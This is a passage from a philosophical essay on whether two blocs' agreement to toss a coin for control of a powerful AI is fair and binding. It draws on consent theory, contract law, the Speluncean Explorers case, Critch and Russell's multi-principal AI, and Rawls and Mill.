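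Joel Feinberg went further with the example of a millionaire who offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother will have sex with him. The millionaire did not cause the illness, but Feinberg held that the offer coerces her because she can refuse only by accepting something intolerable. By the same reasoning, A and B could be coercing each other in the race that neither bloc could stop, since each proposes a toss to a party with no tolerable way to refuse. It would be odd if each could then cancel the agreement because the other had coerced it. The millionaire's offer is objectionable mainly because of what he demands, whereas A and B accept equal terms when they agree to toss an even coin.

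If A did coerce B, B should be able to cancel the agreement, but not whenever it likes. Suppose B could wait for the toss, keep the 10,000 units if it won, and cancel and return to a safe 4,000 if it lost. The agreement would then be worth 7,000 units on average to B, compared with 4,000 if A had never threatened it. A has little standing to object, but B still shouldn't be able to gamble without risk. A reasonable rule would require B to cancel as soon as it safely can. If A's threat lasts until the coin lands, B's silence before the toss shouldn't count against it.

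### Threats from outside

Suppose another state, D, threatens B, and A has nothing to do with it. Philosophers disagree about consent given under a third party's threat. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) discusses a case in which Goodguy hires a bodyguard only because Badguy threatens him. Enoch takes it for granted that Goodguy still owes the bodyguard the fee.

Enoch's proposed explanation is that people always consent to one thing rather than another, and that the effect of their consent depends on who was already entitled to what. If Goodguy pays Badguy, he agrees to pay rather than be hurt. But he already had a right that Badguy not hurt him, so Badguy gains no right to the money. The bodyguard does gain a right to be paid, because Goodguy had no right to his services for free.

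The same reasoning supports a draw that A and B hold to protect themselves. If D is about to attack them both, and only an AI with a single controller could keep D away, then each needs the other's cooperation and neither is obliged to give it without getting something in return. The loser can't cancel the agreement on the grounds that both signed it out of fear of D.

The case is harder if D orders B to sign, because B is then doing exactly what D demanded, whereas Badguy did not want Goodguy to hire a bodyguard. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, holds that a third party's illegitimate threats invalidate consent, just as the recipient's do, if they are strong enough to control the decision. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds that the consent is valid if the person can choose among all the options the recipient has a duty to offer, and the recipient adds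 none that it has a duty to leave out because they reduce the person's autonomy. A would therefore have to ask what it owes B. If A could defeat D's plan just by refusing to hold the draw, without putting B in more danger, it probably should.

Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, argue that such consent is only partly valid. That would suit a case in which A didn't know about D's threat and shut down its own AI programme after B signed. It seems too harsh to make B bear a total loss because of the threat, but B shouldn't be able to leave A with the whole loss from having trusted B.

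### Choosing because nothing else is acceptable

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti's account of voluntary choice gives less weight to who caused the pressure. In her 2004 book *Liberty, Desert and the Market*, she argued that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. Colburn's *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008) retells two of her examples. Daisy wants to leave a city surrounded by desert, but she would die on the way. She is free to go, but she doesn't stay voluntarily. Wendy lives happily in a city surrounded by a fence nobody can cross. She isn't free to go, but she stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying.

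Whether an alternative is acceptable is an objective matter, and Olsaretti suggests judging it by well-being. If it depended on the chooser's opinion, people who thought champagne was the only acceptable drink would never be responsible for drinking it. But the test also depends on what the chooser believes about the alternatives. In one of Colburn's cases, a bank manager opens the safe for a robber because she doesn't know his gun is empty. She could have refused safely, but her choice still isn't voluntary, because she thought she would be shot. A bloc that signs because it believes A's bluff about racing is in the same position.

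The test treats natural and human pressure alike. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a critical discussion of the book, quotes a passage in which Olsaretti compares a man who hands his money to a gunman with a worker who takes any wage to avoid severe hardship. Both choose as they do because they have no acceptable alternative. By the same reasoning, a logarithmic bloc in version two does not sign voluntarily, whether A started the race or nobody could have stopped it. Nor does A, if it has the same values and could not have stopped the race. A linear bloc may be more like Wendy, since it would have chosen the toss even over a safe 4,000 units.

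Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about people who act for moral reasons. Someone who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby may feel that doing anything else would be unacceptable, but it would be strange to say that the rescue was not voluntary. Colburn therefore proposes to count only serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose welfare the chooser treats as their own. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to Colburn, is less convinced and argues that the moral character of the options should count too. Suppose B could survive the race but signs to spare C a war. On Colburn's account, B signs voluntarily, so it could have a weaker claim after losing than a bloc that signed out of fear for itself. It seems unfair for B's concern for others to weaken its claim, which favours Olsaretti's view.

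### The patient who needs surgery

Medicine provides an obvious objection to using Olsaretti's test to decide whether consent is valid. A patient who will die without an operation agrees to it because the alternative, death, is unacceptable. Under the test, her choice isn't voluntary. But if she understood what she was agreeing to, her consent is valid, and the surgeon may operate and charge her for it. So lacking an acceptable alternative can't be enough to invalidate an agreement.

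Olsaretti can accept this, because she offers her test as a condition for making people bear the bad consequences of their choices. A choice can give someone else permission to act without making the chooser responsible for everything that follows. If the operation leaves the patient disabled and nobody was at fault, the surgeon has not wronged her, but it would be cruel to refuse her help because she chose the operation.

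The same distinction applies to the race that neither bloc could stop. B's signature gives A permission to take control of the AI if A wins, but it doesn't show that B should bear the whole loss without help. If A started the race, A is more like a surgeon who poisoned a patient to get her business, and who has no right to a fee even if she still needs him to operate.

There is also a practical reason for the difference. If desperate people could not make binding agreements, nobody could rely on their promises, so they would find it harder to get help. Enforcing their agreements doesn't cause more storms or illnesses, whereas enforcing agreements made under threat encourages more threats.

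Thomas Hobbes would have enforced agreements made under threat as well as those made in desperation. In *Leviathan* (1651), he held that agreements people make out of fear are valid, at least if they need them to save their lives and no sovereign forbids them. He applied this to a weaker prince who makes an unfavourable peace with a stronger one, which is close to the position of two blocs with no government above them. One argument for his view is that a victor has little reason to stop fighting if the defeated side can repudiate any peace it signs in fear. That gives B a reason to keep the peace, but it doesn't show that A did nothing wrong by threatening B. B could abide by the result to avoid a war and still be entitled to an apology, compensation or a renegotiation.

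### What B would have chosen anyway

Hyams (2017), in *When Do Risky Choices Justify Inequality?*, argues against making responsibility depend on having had a reasonable alternative. He leaves coerced choices aside, so his argument applies to desperation but not to threats by A. His main idea is to separate a choice from the risk it involves. Suppose that walking across a frozen pond reduces a person's expected outcome by 20 units, because the ice may break, and that falling through leaves them a further 30 worse off. The person might be responsible for the loss of 20, which results from choosing to walk, but not for the other 30, which results from bad luck.

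Hyams thinks that people are responsible for the first kind of effect however poor their options were. A person who can either get an education and live well or become a drug addict has no reasonable alternative to education, but can still be responsible for choosing it. Defenders of the requirement could reply that only one option has to be reasonable, and that it can be the one chosen. Hyams then imagines an addict who threw away a good life and must now choose between heroin and cocaine. Excusing the second choice would not restore what the addict lost through the first. And in a worldwide famine, when nobody has a decent option, there is even more reason to make people bear the consequences of wasteful choices.

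Hyams thinks that whether someone should bear the bad luck depends on whether they would have preferred a safe option with the same expected outcome. He imagines a person who has to gamble in a casino but loves gambling and would have gambled anyway. It would be strange to compensate this person for losing just because no safe alternative was available. But someone who would have taken the safe option should not have to bear the loss.

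In version two, B's choice raised its expected outcome from about 4,501 units in the race to 5,000.5 in the draw. Losing the toss then left B with 1 unit, 4,999.5 fewer than expected. B may keep the benefit of having chosen well, and the question is what to do about that loss. Hyams makes almost the same distinction as Lippert-Rasmussen between quasi-gambles and gambles proper, so he would redistribute the loss if B is a square-root or logarithmic bloc. But he doesn't think a bad choice cancels the claim to compensation for bad luck.

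Olsaretti suggested that when people have mixed motives, we could ask whether they would have made the same choice if they had had an acceptable alternative. In *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, Hyams (2019) objects that the result of such a test can depend on which alternative we imagine. A linear bloc would turn down a safe 4,000 units to toss the coin, but it would take a safe 6,000. Hyams's own earlier test avoids this problem by fixing the alternative at the expected value of the gamble. But in the example, no safe division could have given both blocs 5,000.5 units, so B can hardly complain that A withheld that option.

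If the complaint is against A, the relevant alternative is the best one A could and should have offered. Hyams borrows Richard Arneson's example of a picnicker who was determined not to take an umbrella. If rain spoils the picnic, the fact that no umbrella was available gives him no better claim to compensation. Likewise, if A wrongly refused to discuss a safe division, the refusal made no difference to what a linear bloc did. A logarithmic bloc would have accepted any safe share above 100 units, so it lost almost everything because of the refusal. Both blocs can object to A's refusal, but only the logarithmic one can say that the refusal caused its loss.

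### Duress and unconscionability in law

Contract law uses a test similar to Wertheimer's. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American law, lets a party cancel a contract for duress if the other side got its agreement through an improper threat that left that party no reasonable alternative. Improper threats include threats to commit a crime and bad-faith threats to break an existing contract. Because the test requires a threat, hardship that nobody caused does not count as duress.

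If the threat came from a third party, the victim can still cancel the agreement unless the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threat, and either gave something of value or relied materially on the agreement. If A was innocent and had already shut down its AI programme, it would have a good defence. The victim must also act within a reasonable time after the danger has passed. Courts consider whether the delay let the victim speculate at the other side's risk, so B could not wait to see how the coin fell before objecting.

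Unconscionability is a separate ground that doesn't require a threat. American courts usually look for a lack of meaningful choice together with terms that unreasonably favour the other side. They judge the terms as of the time of signing, so losing a fair toss is no evidence of unconscionability. Suppose that, hours before the race begins, A demands a 54 per cent chance of winning and leaves B with 46. Compared with the race, A gains nine percentage points and B gains one. A court might not find this extreme enough to intervene, but B would have a complaint about how A used the deadline, which it wouldn't have if they had agreed to toss an even coin.

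The rule between states is narrower. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. The states that drafted the convention condemned economic and political coercion in a separate declaration, but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty. A bloc that forced B to sign by threatening to outbuild it might therefore break no treaty rule, even if it treated B unjustly.

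### The Speluncean Explorers

In *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a case in which desperate people agree to draw lots and one of them changes his mind. A landslide traps five cavers, and ten workmen die trying to dig them out. On the twentieth day, the cavers learn by radio that their rescue will take at least ten more days and that they are unlikely to live that long without food. One of them, Roger Whetmore, asks whether they could survive by eating one of the group, and a doctor reluctantly says yes. Nobody outside will tell them whether they should draw lots.

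Whetmore has a pair of dice and proposes to use them. The others are reluctant but eventually agree, and after much discussion of the mathematics they settle on a method. Before anyone throws, Whetmore withdraws, saying he would rather wait another week. The others accuse him of breaking faith and go ahead. One of them throws for him and asks whether he objects to the fairness of the throw, and he says he does not. He loses, and they kill and eat him on the twenty-third day. Rescuers reach the other four on the thirty-second. A court convicts them of murder, and the convictions stand because the appeal judges are evenly divided.

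If we leave aside whether anyone can validly stake their life, the cavers' desperation doesn't invalidate the original agreement. Nobody in the cave caused the landslide, all five faced the same danger, and they deliberated with as much information as they could get. In these respects the cavers resemble two blocs that could not have stopped the race.

Whetmore withdrew before the first throw, when he knew nothing about who was likely to lose. If he had waited until the others had all thrown safely, he would have been trying to keep the benefits of the draw while escaping its risk. As it was, the other four could have held a draw among themselves, which would have raised each person's risk from 20 to 25 per cent if the method gave everyone an equal chance. They could fairly have told Whetmore that he would get none of the food.

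Whetmore may still have let the other cavers down by withdrawing from the agreement. But having a complaint about a broken promise does not always entitle people to act as if it had been kept. Tatting, one of Fuller's judges, objects that treating the agreement as irrevocable would make the law of contract more fundamental than the law of murder, and would let the cavers enforce their bargain by violence.

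If B withdraws the day before the toss, A loses about 500 units on average, because it now faces the race instead of the draw. It loses more if it has already shut down its own programme. B may owe A compensation for this, but it doesn't follow that A may toss the coin on B's behalf and seize the AI if A wins. If both blocs want an agreement that neither can leave, they can say so in the contract and hand their access codes to a neutral custodian beforehand. Fuller's cavers had no such arrangement. Withdrawing after a lost toss is much worse than withdrawing before it, because by then B has had its chance to win.

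Whetmore's statement that the throw was fair doesn't restore the consent he had withdrawn. His companions asked him about the dice after they had made it clear that they would go ahead whatever he wanted. Someone whom the state wrongly enters in a conscription lottery can admit that the officials mixed the tickets properly and still object to being entered. Likewise, if A holds the toss over B's objection and B's inspector certifies the coin, B gives up its complaint about how A ran the toss but can still complain about having been in the draw at all.

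### How observers judge a forced choice

Most of these arguments imply that choosing the only tolerable option matters little to whether a person should bear a loss. In *Choice and personal responsibility*, Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary people agree. The 2018 draft describes two experiments with 8,616 participants in all. In the first, 422 students in Norway spent half an hour rearranging jumbled words into sentences, and a lottery then gave each either 800 kroner or nothing. Each student also acted as a spectator who could transfer money from a winner to a loser in another pair.

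The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. In the first, the workers had no choice about the lottery. In the second, which the researchers called a nominal choice, the workers chose whether a yellow or a green ball would win, although both were equally likely. In the third, called a forced choice, they could avoid the lottery only by accepting 25 kroner, a sixteenth of its average payment.

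In the second experiment, 5,757 spectators from the general population of Norway divided smaller sums between workers recruited online. The table shows how many spectators split the money equally. Its figures for the second experiment come from the groups in which the workers had done a task.

| What the workers had chosen | Students who split equally | General population who split equally |
|---|---|---|
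| Nothing | 63% | 78% |
| The colour of the ball | 42% | 61% |
| The lottery over a tiny payment | 47% | 58% |

In the general population, 5 per cent of spectators gave the loser nothing when the workers had made no choice, compared with 11 per cent after a nominal choice and 17 per cent after a forced one. The forced choice still had a large effect when the alternative to the lottery was no money or even a small loss. The spectators didn't seem confused about chance. About 82 per cent of those who judged the nominal choice said that the workers had no control over what they earned, and the effect was much the same among those spectators. The published version, *Choice and Personal Responsibility* (Cappelen, Fest and colleagues, 2022), reports the same main result.

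Version two fits the draft's formal definition of a forced choice, which is close to Knight's idea of a dominant gamble. The experiment therefore suggests that many people would hold B's signature against it even if they knew B's alternative. But more than half of the general population still split the money equally after a forced choice, and the workers had not promised to let the winner keep it. Nobody had threatened them either, so the results don't show how people would judge a bloc that had signed because of A's threats.

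The spectators' reaction to the nominal choice is harder to defend. If choosing yellow instead of green made a loser less deserving of help, A could weaken B's claim just by letting B call heads or tails. B would still have a 50 per cent chance of winning and would be no freer to refuse the draw.

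## Agreement based on mistaken or conflicting beliefs

A bloc can sign without being threatened or desperate and still be mistaken. It is unlikely to be wrong about the odds of the toss, because both blocs can inspect the coin and watch it land. But whether to accept the toss also depends on what would happen after a refusal and what losing would be like, which a bloc can't learn by inspecting the coin.

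Blocs that know the coin is fair can still sign because of other mistaken beliefs. Suppose a logarithmic bloc is in version one but believes it is in version two, where refusal leads to a race. It values the toss at 100 units and the race at about 63, so it signs and gives up a safe 4,000. A square-root bloc values the toss at about 2,550 units, so it should refuse in version one. But it would sign if it wrongly expected A to be a generous winner, so that losing would be as good as having a little over 700 units.

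### Two duellists

Sometimes parties agree only because of their mistakes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he needs better than a five-in-six chance of winning to prefer the duel. Each thinks his own chance is at least 85 per cent. Under the Pareto principle, which economists usually accept, society should prefer whatever everyone concerned prefers, which here is the duel. Yet if the two men shared any single estimate of the odds, at least one would back out.

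The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on what to do but for conflicting reasons. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The rest want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin thinks an international body should not treat their unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge. He doesn't conclude that it should refuse, because conflicting reasons don't support that either. His argument doesn't assume that anyone is irrational.

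### When both blocs expect to win

A public coin toss prevents this contradiction about the odds. If each bloc were 80 per cent sure of winning the race, both would refuse to toss. The danger arises if they replace the coin with something each expects to win, such as a contest between their AI systems in which the bloc whose system scores higher takes control.

Suppose each bloc puts its own chance of winning the contest at 80 per cent. Only one can win, so their true chances cannot total more than 100 per cent, and at least one bloc is wrong. If the contest is even, both overestimate their chances by 30 percentage points. Two square-root blocs in version one would refuse a fair coin toss but accept this contest, because each values it at about 6,430 units, well above the safe 4,000. Together they value their prospects at nearly 12,900 units, when only 10,001 exist. If the contest is even,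 each has exchanged a safe 4,000 units for a prospect worth about 2,550 to it.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for such cases. A unanimous preference carries its usual weight only if there is a single belief that would make all the parties want the deal if they all held it. Nobody has to actually hold that belief. A bet on the price of oil fails the test because no single forecast could make both sides want it. An investment can pass, even when the parties disagree about its prospects. Suppose a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90 per cent chance of success but can't bear the risk of paying for it herself, while an investor who doesn't mind risk puts the chance at 30 per cent. If they agreed on either figure, both would still want him to fund it.

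In version one, the result of this test depends on the blocs' attitudes to risk. A square-root bloc needs about a 63 per cent chance of winning to prefer the contest to a safe 4,000, and no shared forecast gives both blocs that chance. A linear bloc needs only about 40 per cent, so two linear blocs would both accept at even odds. They may be just as overconfident, but their agreement doesn't depend on their overconfidence. In version two, an even contest is better than the race for any bloc that prefers more to less, so the agreement passes the test.

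If the agreement fails, a mediator can't defend the contest by saying it improved both sides' prospects. But B may still have to keep its word. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from the democratic idea that a decision is legitimate because the people themselves made it. He thinks conflicting reasons probably cause the democratic idea some difficulty, though not enough to call it into question. Similarly, B made its own decision about its own resources and could have asked why A was so confident. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say only that society can't use the duellists' agreement to justify the duel, and leave open whether the duel should take place. B's signature can therefore bind B without being evidence that the contest was a good idea. It would be different if A had secretly watched B's system fail its tests, because A would then have exploited B's mistake.

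### Agreeing because of what each side doesn't know

The parties can also share a mistaken belief. In Mongin's example, two people each draw a ball from an urn that is nearly all black, look at it privately and put it back. Both draw white. Each thinks the other almost certainly drew black, so both say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both answers can work out that both drew white, so the total is two. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this problem as "complementary ignorance".

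Two blocs could enter a draw this way. Suppose that enforcing a safe division takes two inventions, one for inspecting chips and one for inspecting software, and each bloc has secretly made one of them. Each thinks the other is unlikely to have the invention it lacks. Both sincerely conclude that nobody can enforce a division, so they toss the coin as if they were in version two. If they had pooled what they knew, they would have been in version one.

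If the secrets come out after the toss, B can't accuse A of cheating, since both kept the same kind of secret. But their shared reason for tossing was false, and the test for bets would not have revealed this, because their beliefs agreed. Exchanging information before signing could prevent this mistake, but rivals have good reasons not to do so. A mediator who could hear both secrets in confidence would therefore be very useful.

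### An AI that settles bets

Control of a shared AI can also shift from one party to another without any draw when the parties have conflicting beliefs. Critch proved a result about this in January 2017, and Critch and Russell (2017) developed it in *Servant of Many Masters*. It concerns a machine that serves several principals (people or organisations). The principals want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for another, when each judges by its own beliefs. If they all have the same beliefs, the machine can give each principal's interests a fixed weight. If their beliefs differ, the weights may have to change as the machine learns about the world.

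The paper's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. An equal split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, so both prefer this rule, although it amounts to a bet.

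In general, a machine that has made observations $o$ should choose the action that maximises

$$w^1 P^1(o)\,E^1[U^1] + w^2 P^2(o)\,E^2[U^2].$$

Here $w^1$ and $w^2$ are the starting weights, which the principals can bargain over. $P^1(o)$ is the probability the first principal assigned to those observations, given what the machine did, and $E^1[U^1]$ is how well the action would serve that principal according to its own beliefs. The machine therefore multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to what happened.

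Suppose that blocs A and B start with equal weights, and that A gave a probability of 0.9 to the first thing the AI observes while B gave it 0.1. A's weight is now 9 times B's. If A and B also gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the second thing it observes, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. How much B loses depends on what the blocs value. If the AI has 10,000 units to divide and both blocs have logarithmic utility, it gives each a share in proportion to its weight. B would get 1,000 units if the AI divided them after one observation and about 122 if it divided them after two. If both blocs had linear utility, the AI would give A everything after a single observation.

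Even cautious blocs might agree to this. With one observation to come, each bloc with logarithmic utility expects a 90 per cent chance of 9,000 units and a 10 per cent chance of 1,000. It values that prospect as much as a guaranteed 7,200 units or so, compared with 5,000 from an equal split.

Small disagreements have the same effect more slowly. Suppose A thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening each day and B thinks the chance is 50 per cent. If it happens on 60 of the first 100 days, A's weight is about 7.5 times B's. If it happens on 600 of the first 1,000, A's weight is more than 500 million times B's, and B has lost nearly all its influence because its estimate was ten percentage points too low.

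Desai, Critch and Russell tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that it would never slip. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that it would slip on one step in five. When no steps slipped, the agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful steps it turned towards goal 1. The second principal's estimate of its own prospects stayed high until the turn and then fell sharply. On slippery ice, the agent's first step slipped, and the first principal, who had thought this impossible, lost all its weight at once.

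### Whether B took the risk knowingly

Dworkin counts a loss as option luck if the gamble was deliberate and the loser should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know the machine's policy and each other's beliefs. On that assumption, B knew that it could end up behind by 81 to 1. It accepted this risk of losing nearly everything, but it put the chance at only 1 per cent, while A put it at 81 per cent.

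Dworkin's definition of option luck sets no standard for how accurately a gambler must estimate the odds. B had heard A's estimate and kept to its own, so if B could also have chosen fixed weights, it seems fair to call most of B's loss bad option luck. It is less clear that the risk was isolated, since the AI settles another small bet whenever it observes something the two blocs disagreed about.

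Real parties may know much less than Critch and Russell assume. Critch told the podcast host Filan (2020) that if his research did harm, it would probably be because somebody ran the formula and people found themselves "unwittingly signed on" to it. Suppose B's leaders asked their engineers for a policy that both blocs would like as much as possible, and nobody told them the policy would contain bets. They would have chosen it deliberately, but without knowing that they were gambling. B could then complain about how it entered the arrangement, which it could not do if it had agreed to an openly described coin toss.

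Critch presented his result as exposing a trade-off, not as a recommendation. He told Filan that letting people bet on their beliefs makes cooperation more attractive at the start but is unfair later to those whose beliefs were wrong. He wanted the parties to share information first. Critch and Russell also note that the arrangement helps only if the principals still uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. B may be unwilling to do that when it has almost no influence left.

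Financial markets can work similarly. If people can trade on every future event, those with less accurate beliefs tend to lose wealth to those with more accurate ones. The formula for this also multiplies weights by probabilities. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, argue that restricting such trade can therefore be worthwhile, but they admit that regulators don't know the true odds either. In one example, one trader puts the chance of an event at 60 per cent and the other at 40. Equal sharing is better for both than betting when the true chance is between about 45 and 55 per cent. Outside that range, the better forecaster gains from the bet. A bloc with good evidence for its forecasts could likewise object to fixed weights.

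Critch said in 2020 that few people had followed up his result. Economists have continued to study a related problem: how one planner could respect every preference that people share when their beliefs differ. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, extends earlier proofs that respecting all these preferences can force the planner to ignore somebody. In his model, where people may be unsure which probabilities to use, the planner must ignore somebody unless everyone agrees on at least one most plausible set of probabilities. Even a slight difference can be enough. Critch and Russell's machine avoids the problem at the outset because it judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, rather than by a single view of the world. But B may still end up with almost no weight.

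### Regretting the result and regretting the decision

Losing is not evidence that B reasoned badly. A linear bloc that turned down a safe 4,000 units and lost the toss may wish it had refused the toss, but with the same information it should make the same choice again. In Forethought's terms, its regret is ex post, not ex ante.

A false belief doesn't always come from flawed reasoning. Suppose B signed because it thought nobody could enforce a division. If its staff had already written a report explaining how to enforce one, and its leaders never read it, B misjudged the deal at the time. If someone invented the method a year after the toss, B's belief was false but its reasoning may have been sound. Forethought would let deals lapse only when a party seriously misjudged the terms given what was knowable at the time, which covers the unread report but not the later invention.

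Forethought uses the Russian vouchers to illustrate how widespread such misjudgements can be. The sales left a small number of insiders with enormous wealth. During hyperinflation, the sellers had exchanged an asset they didn't understand for cash they urgently needed, so the case involves both mistake and desperation rather than a lost gamble. A government negotiating over an AI would have far better advice than those citizens had, but its experts could also be badly wrong, because nobody has ever priced a share of the resources that a very powerful AI might make available.

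### Testing whether the parties understand

One Forethought proposal is to admit only parties who can show that they understand what they are staking. Ideally, the test would also check for good judgement and screen out impulsive parties. Forethought concedes that people would disagree about how strict the test should be, as they do about consent to organ donation and euthanasia.

Mediators could ask blocs A and B separately what each expects to happen if it refuses, what its people's lives would be like ten years after losing, and how likely it thinks it is to win. If the two blocs' estimates of their own chances added up to 160 per cent, the mediators could tell them so before they signed. Separate questioning might also reveal that each bloc had half of a method for enforcing a division, if both trusted the mediators enough to describe what they had.

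In version one, a bloc that failed the test would miss the toss and keep its safe 4,000 units. In version two, it would have to race, which is worse than the toss by any measure. So in version two the mediators should use the test to correct mistakes, and they should let a bloc that still did badly sign if its only alternative was the race.

### Letting a future model cancel the deal

Forethought also suggests that the parties could let a future AI model review their deal and cancel it if it was badly conceived. Courts already release people from contracts for duress, unconscionability and some kinds of mistake, but not for ordinary poor judgement. Such a clause could go further, and a later model might judge more wisely than anyone available at the time of signing. Reckless parties may leave out a voluntary clause, so Forethought would consider making one compulsory for some deals.

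After a draw, only the loser has a reason to ask for a review, even if both blocs reasoned equally badly. The review should therefore happen automatically, whoever wins, and B must be as ready to give up 10,000 units if it wins as to recover its old share if it loses. Hindsight could also bias the review. Even if the parties gave the model only documents from before the toss, a model built years later would probably know who controlled the AI and might judge the loser's decision more foolish for that reason. Using a model from before the toss would avoid this, but the parties would lose the extra wisdom they had waited for.

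The model would also need to distinguish bad reasoning from unusual values. A bloc with linear values that gives up a safe 4,000 units for an even chance of 10,000 may look reckless to a judge with logarithmic values. If the model cancelled the deal for that reason, it would replace the bloc's attitude to risk with its own. The parties should therefore record their values and reasons before the toss, so the model can check whether the decision made sense in those terms.

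### Judging the winner

When A controls the shared AI, B can hardly rely on that AI to decide whether A should keep control. A could retrain it, choose what evidence it receives or ignore its decision. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for software agents that work for different owners, addresses a more modest form of the problem. Where no owner has authority over the others' agents, they must settle disputes by mutual agreement, by rules they accepted beforehand or through an arbiter they have all accepted.

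For private wagers, Forethought imagines two people choosing a model from a developer they both roughly trust, agreeing on the question's wording and the date, and first requiring the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. Two blocs could do something similar and each keep a copy of the chosen model, so that neither could secretly alter it. But if they planned to use a future model, then after the toss A might control every developer capable of building one.

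Even an honest verdict would be useless if A could ignore it. The blocs could hold the review after the toss but before A receives full control, with a neutral custodian keeping some of the access codes until then. That would protect B, but A would not know for a while whether its win would stand. If the review came years later, B might have dismantled its own AI programme, and cancelling the agreement would not restore its earlier position.

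Forethought suggests a jointly built, AI-run treaty force, which might be able to take control back from A. But if both blocs trusted the force enough to do that, they could probably have used it to police a safe division instead. Two cautious blocs would then have had no reason to toss a coin.

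## Whether anyone can agree to lose everything

Suppose that when B signed in version one, nobody had threatened it, its leaders understood the odds, and no later review could fault their reasoning. B may still ask whether a signature can bind it to a loss this large and lasting. In Forethought's figures, each power holds 10 units before the contest begins, so a loser left with 1 unit is poorer than when it started and has no share in the gains. It may also be unable to recover. Forethought worries most about unwise early deals in a world where people can no longer earn back lost wealth by working.

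### Promises that a loser could not keep

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the rules with the highest average well-being, even if some people did very badly under them. Rawls thought they should first secure basic liberties and a decent minimum for everyone.

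Part of Rawls's case rests on what he called the strains of commitment. The people in his thought experiment make an agreement, and he held that anyone who makes an agreement must be able to honour it "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case". *The strains of commitment* (Waldron, 2015) quotes the remark and notes that on some readings it is central to Rawls's argument against utilitarianism.

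The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains why the requirement rules out Harsanyi's gamble. The agreement is permanent, so nobody can renegotiate it after learning they did badly. Everyone must also enter it in good faith, which for Rawls means expecting to support the rules willingly, not just put up with them. Hardly anyone could willingly sacrifice their prospects so that better-off people could have even more. Someone who accepted the gamble would therefore be promising support they couldn't give if they lost.

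Suppose B agreed to the draw intending to collect the prize if it won, and knowing it would never hand over its access codes if it lost. A then has a complaint, but B is still bound, because it can hardly escape a promise by showing that it made the promise dishonestly. Rawls's argument is more useful before the toss, as a reason for A not to rely on such a promise and for mediators not to draft one.

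An anti-paternalist, who thinks people should be free to make their own serious mistakes, can reply that parties differ in what they can bear. Rawls's people have to be cautious because they don't know their own values. The Encyclopedia adds that even somebody representing a keen gambler should refuse to stake her basic liberties, since she might end up in a repressive society that gave her little chance to gamble again. A and B, however, know what they value. If a linear bloc sincerely expects to keep its word with 1 unit left, Rawls can't prove it wrong, though the leaders who signed may no longer be in office by then.

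Rawls's people can also choose a safer alternative, which B lacks in version two. Without the toss, B would face a race at worse odds. The loser of a race ends up as poor as the loser of a toss, but it has promised nothing and may go on resisting. If neither bloc can believe the other's promise to accept ruin, there will be no toss and both will have to race. A guaranteed payment to the loser could make the promise believable. A linear bloc loses nothing on average by agreeing to this, because it is as likely to receive the payment as to make it. The payment is therefore worthwhile if it makes the loser even slightly less likely to fight.

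The blocs could instead have a neutral custodian transfer the codes automatically, so that B couldn't break its word. This would address A's worry but not Rawls's. He wanted terms that the losers could support, and being unable to resist the result gives B no more reason to support it.

### Selling one's freedom

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended the law's refusal to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill generally wanted society to leave adults alone when their choices affected only themselves, out of respect for their liberty. But he argued that a person who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide. Mill concluded that being "allowed to alienate his freedom" is not freedom.

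He thought the reasoning applied well beyond slavery. He cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time, but thought Humboldt had paid too little attention to those who come to rely on them.

B risks less by agreeing to the draw than a person gives up by selling himself into slavery. If A respects B's independence, B's people can still vote, travel and choose their work after losing. But if the AI determines what anyone can build, buy or defend, they may be free only as long as A permits it. The more their freedom would depend on A's permission, the better Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery applies to the draw.

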